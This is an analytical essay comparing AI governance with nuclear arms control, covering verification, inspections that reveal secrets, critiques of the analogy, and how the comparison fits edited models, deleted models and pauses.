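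Know-how probably lasts longer in AI than in nuclear weapons. Much of the skill of making nuclear weapons is tacit and fades when people stop practising it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) stresses that people can copy and share technical knowledge about AI indefinitely. Much of that knowledge is code that runs as written, and current models can explain it or write more. However, leading companies keep some of their methods secret, and AI research has never halted for long, so we don't know how much their staff would forget if it did.

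| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Who makes the comparison | How alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Sastry and colleagues | Fairly close |
| Shared civilian and military equipment | Yes, but enrichment levels indicate the purpose | Yes, and often the same model serves both | Klyman and Piliero | Partly |
| Time as the thing to protect | Breakout time | Time from a permitted model to a dangerous one | The September 2026 proposal | Close |
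| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A copy of the weights costs almost nothing | Sastry and colleagues | Not alike |
| Amount needed | Hardly changes | Falls each year | Toner | Not alike |
| Effect on further progress | A bomb does not help make another | Models speed up AI research | The September 2026 proposal | Not alike |
| Know-how | Fades without practice | Widely published and partly held by models | AI Frontiers, on how easily it spreads | Probably not alike |

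### Proving that a capability is gone

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and other experts can check the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect what harm an AI system could do. Some researchers try to infer a model's abilities from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept as conclusive.

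Testing a model's behaviour does not solve the problem, since a model that fails a test may still have the capability. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting called models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model's failure at one dangerous task is therefore weak evidence that it will fail at a related one.

The absence of a capability is hard to prove in nuclear cases too, as the mistaken American judgement about Iraq in 2002 showed. But in those cases the doubt is mostly about what a state might be hiding elsewhere. Testers of an edited AI model can have access to every weight and still not know whether the capability remains. They also have to consider whether unedited copies exist.

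Even a successful violation could go unnoticed. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, recalls that British and American aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Rehman expects there to be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligent AI.

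### Inspection that reveals too much

A state may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret. If it does not let inspectors in, an agreement can hold only when

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheater would be with new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight states give to the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the reward the cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

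Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But inspectors may also learn where the inspected state is weak or how best to attack it. If they learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by breaking the agreement and using the information. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough to reassure one state and safe enough for the other.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This made other governments suspect that Iraq still had weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships,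 which spies could count without inspections.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, applies the same argument to AI. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. To check a declaration, inspectors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and what they are doing. From this, a rival could work out how fast the inspected country can assemble computing power, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models.

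How badly this affects an agreement depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the distance between a technology's civilian and military uses affects the chances of cooperation. Daley draws on its contrast between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres fall somewhere between the two, because they are large and use a lot of power, but permitted and forbidden work can look much the same from outside.

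Better monitoring technology can make the problem worse. AI that analyses inspection records for violations can also extract secrets from them, and a government has to consider what future systems might find in records it hands over today. If it shares less as a result, its rival is less sure that it is complying and asks for more access. Opponents of the agreement at home can use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

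Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from unrelated information and let the inspected country check what they collected and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

### What nuclear verification achieved

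Nuclear negotiators found ways around some of these difficulties. For example, when American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles, the host country opened the front of the missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads to hide their design (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

Baker examined three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, American agreements with Moscow to limit them, and bans on testing them. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind had no known major failures. This record is encouraging but limited, since it includes only a few known attempts at serious violations and would not include undetected ones.

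Weaker nuclear inspection systems have failed. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to some of them. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that most states could not build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA got stronger powers to look for hidden sites, but only in countries that ratified the new rules. Koopmanschap and Barten worry about hidden data centres, which suggests that AI negotiators could repeat the nuclear negotiators' mistake.

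Baker recommends developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited system early, with legal powers that governments can easily extend. With that preparation, Baker expects the main foreseeable obstacles to be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. This conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, under an agreement that relies on mechanisms built into those chips, so it largely leaves out small experiments and the retraining of a downloaded model.

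Baker also roughly estimated that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less. The world has many more AI chips now, so the cost could be higher.

### The case against the analogy

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, complained that comparing AI with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers makes the case more fully, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, that none of its inputs is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that its strategic value rises gradually. By contrast, a country either has a nuclear bomb or does not, and even an old one changes how other countries treat it.

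The objection about withholding inputs is partly convincing. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make comparable chips themselves. But a control that lasts only some years can still gain time, and AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can do so.

The contrast in strategic value is less sharp than it looks. Governments bargained with Iran, and later bombed it, over degrees of nuclear capability short of a weapon. AI could also have thresholds, such as the point where a model can help a novice make a pathogen. Even by the article's account, superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage.

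Sceptics mostly want rules on how people use AI. AI Frontiers proposes building on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as those for medicines and civil aviation. Klyman and Piliero point to a Cold War agreement that restricted how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other without limiting the ships themselves. Such rules could reduce accidents and some misuse, but they would do little to stop someone who has a dangerous model and intends to break the rules.

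Hatz replies that much of the criticism assumes researchers want to copy nuclear institutions. Many use nuclear history to describe a problem precisely, to learn from failures, or to show that governments once considered very ambitious plans. For them, discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a useful result. I find this a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't help a proposal that depends on AI behaving like uranium.

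### Edited models, deleted models and pauses

The nuclear comparison fits edited models least well. A dismantled warhead with its pit in storage resembles a model trained to refuse, because both keep the most valuable part, but reassembling a warhead takes a specialised plant, while undoing refusal training takes very little effort. Diluted uranium is also a poor analogy for machine unlearning, since inspectors can measure the dilution and a state would need centrifuges to reverse it. A model that never learned the hazardous material is closer to a state that never acquired uranium, except that a user can supply some of the missing material in a prompt.

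Whether the comparison holds for a deleted model depends on who had the weights. A company that deletes the only copies of a closed model is much like a state that destroys its bomb material but keeps its plants and engineers. Cliff and colleagues' advice to remove the plants as well as the material makes sense here, although competitors' progress would keep making the model cheaper to rebuild. If the company had already published the weights, the comparison would fail, because others could have downloaded copies, and bomb material can't be copied.

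Pauses have the most in common with nuclear agreements. Like those agreements, they concern large industrial sites, a few suppliers and a margin of time, all of which inspectors have experience with. Better methods can shorten the margin in the nuclear case too, as Iran's experience with advanced centrifuges showed. But AI methods improve much faster, and in Gan's model, growth in compute alone shortens the response window.

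The politics of nuclear agreements may be harder to copy. Daley notes that some of them depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. A government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to accept limits, or even to warn its rival of what it is building.
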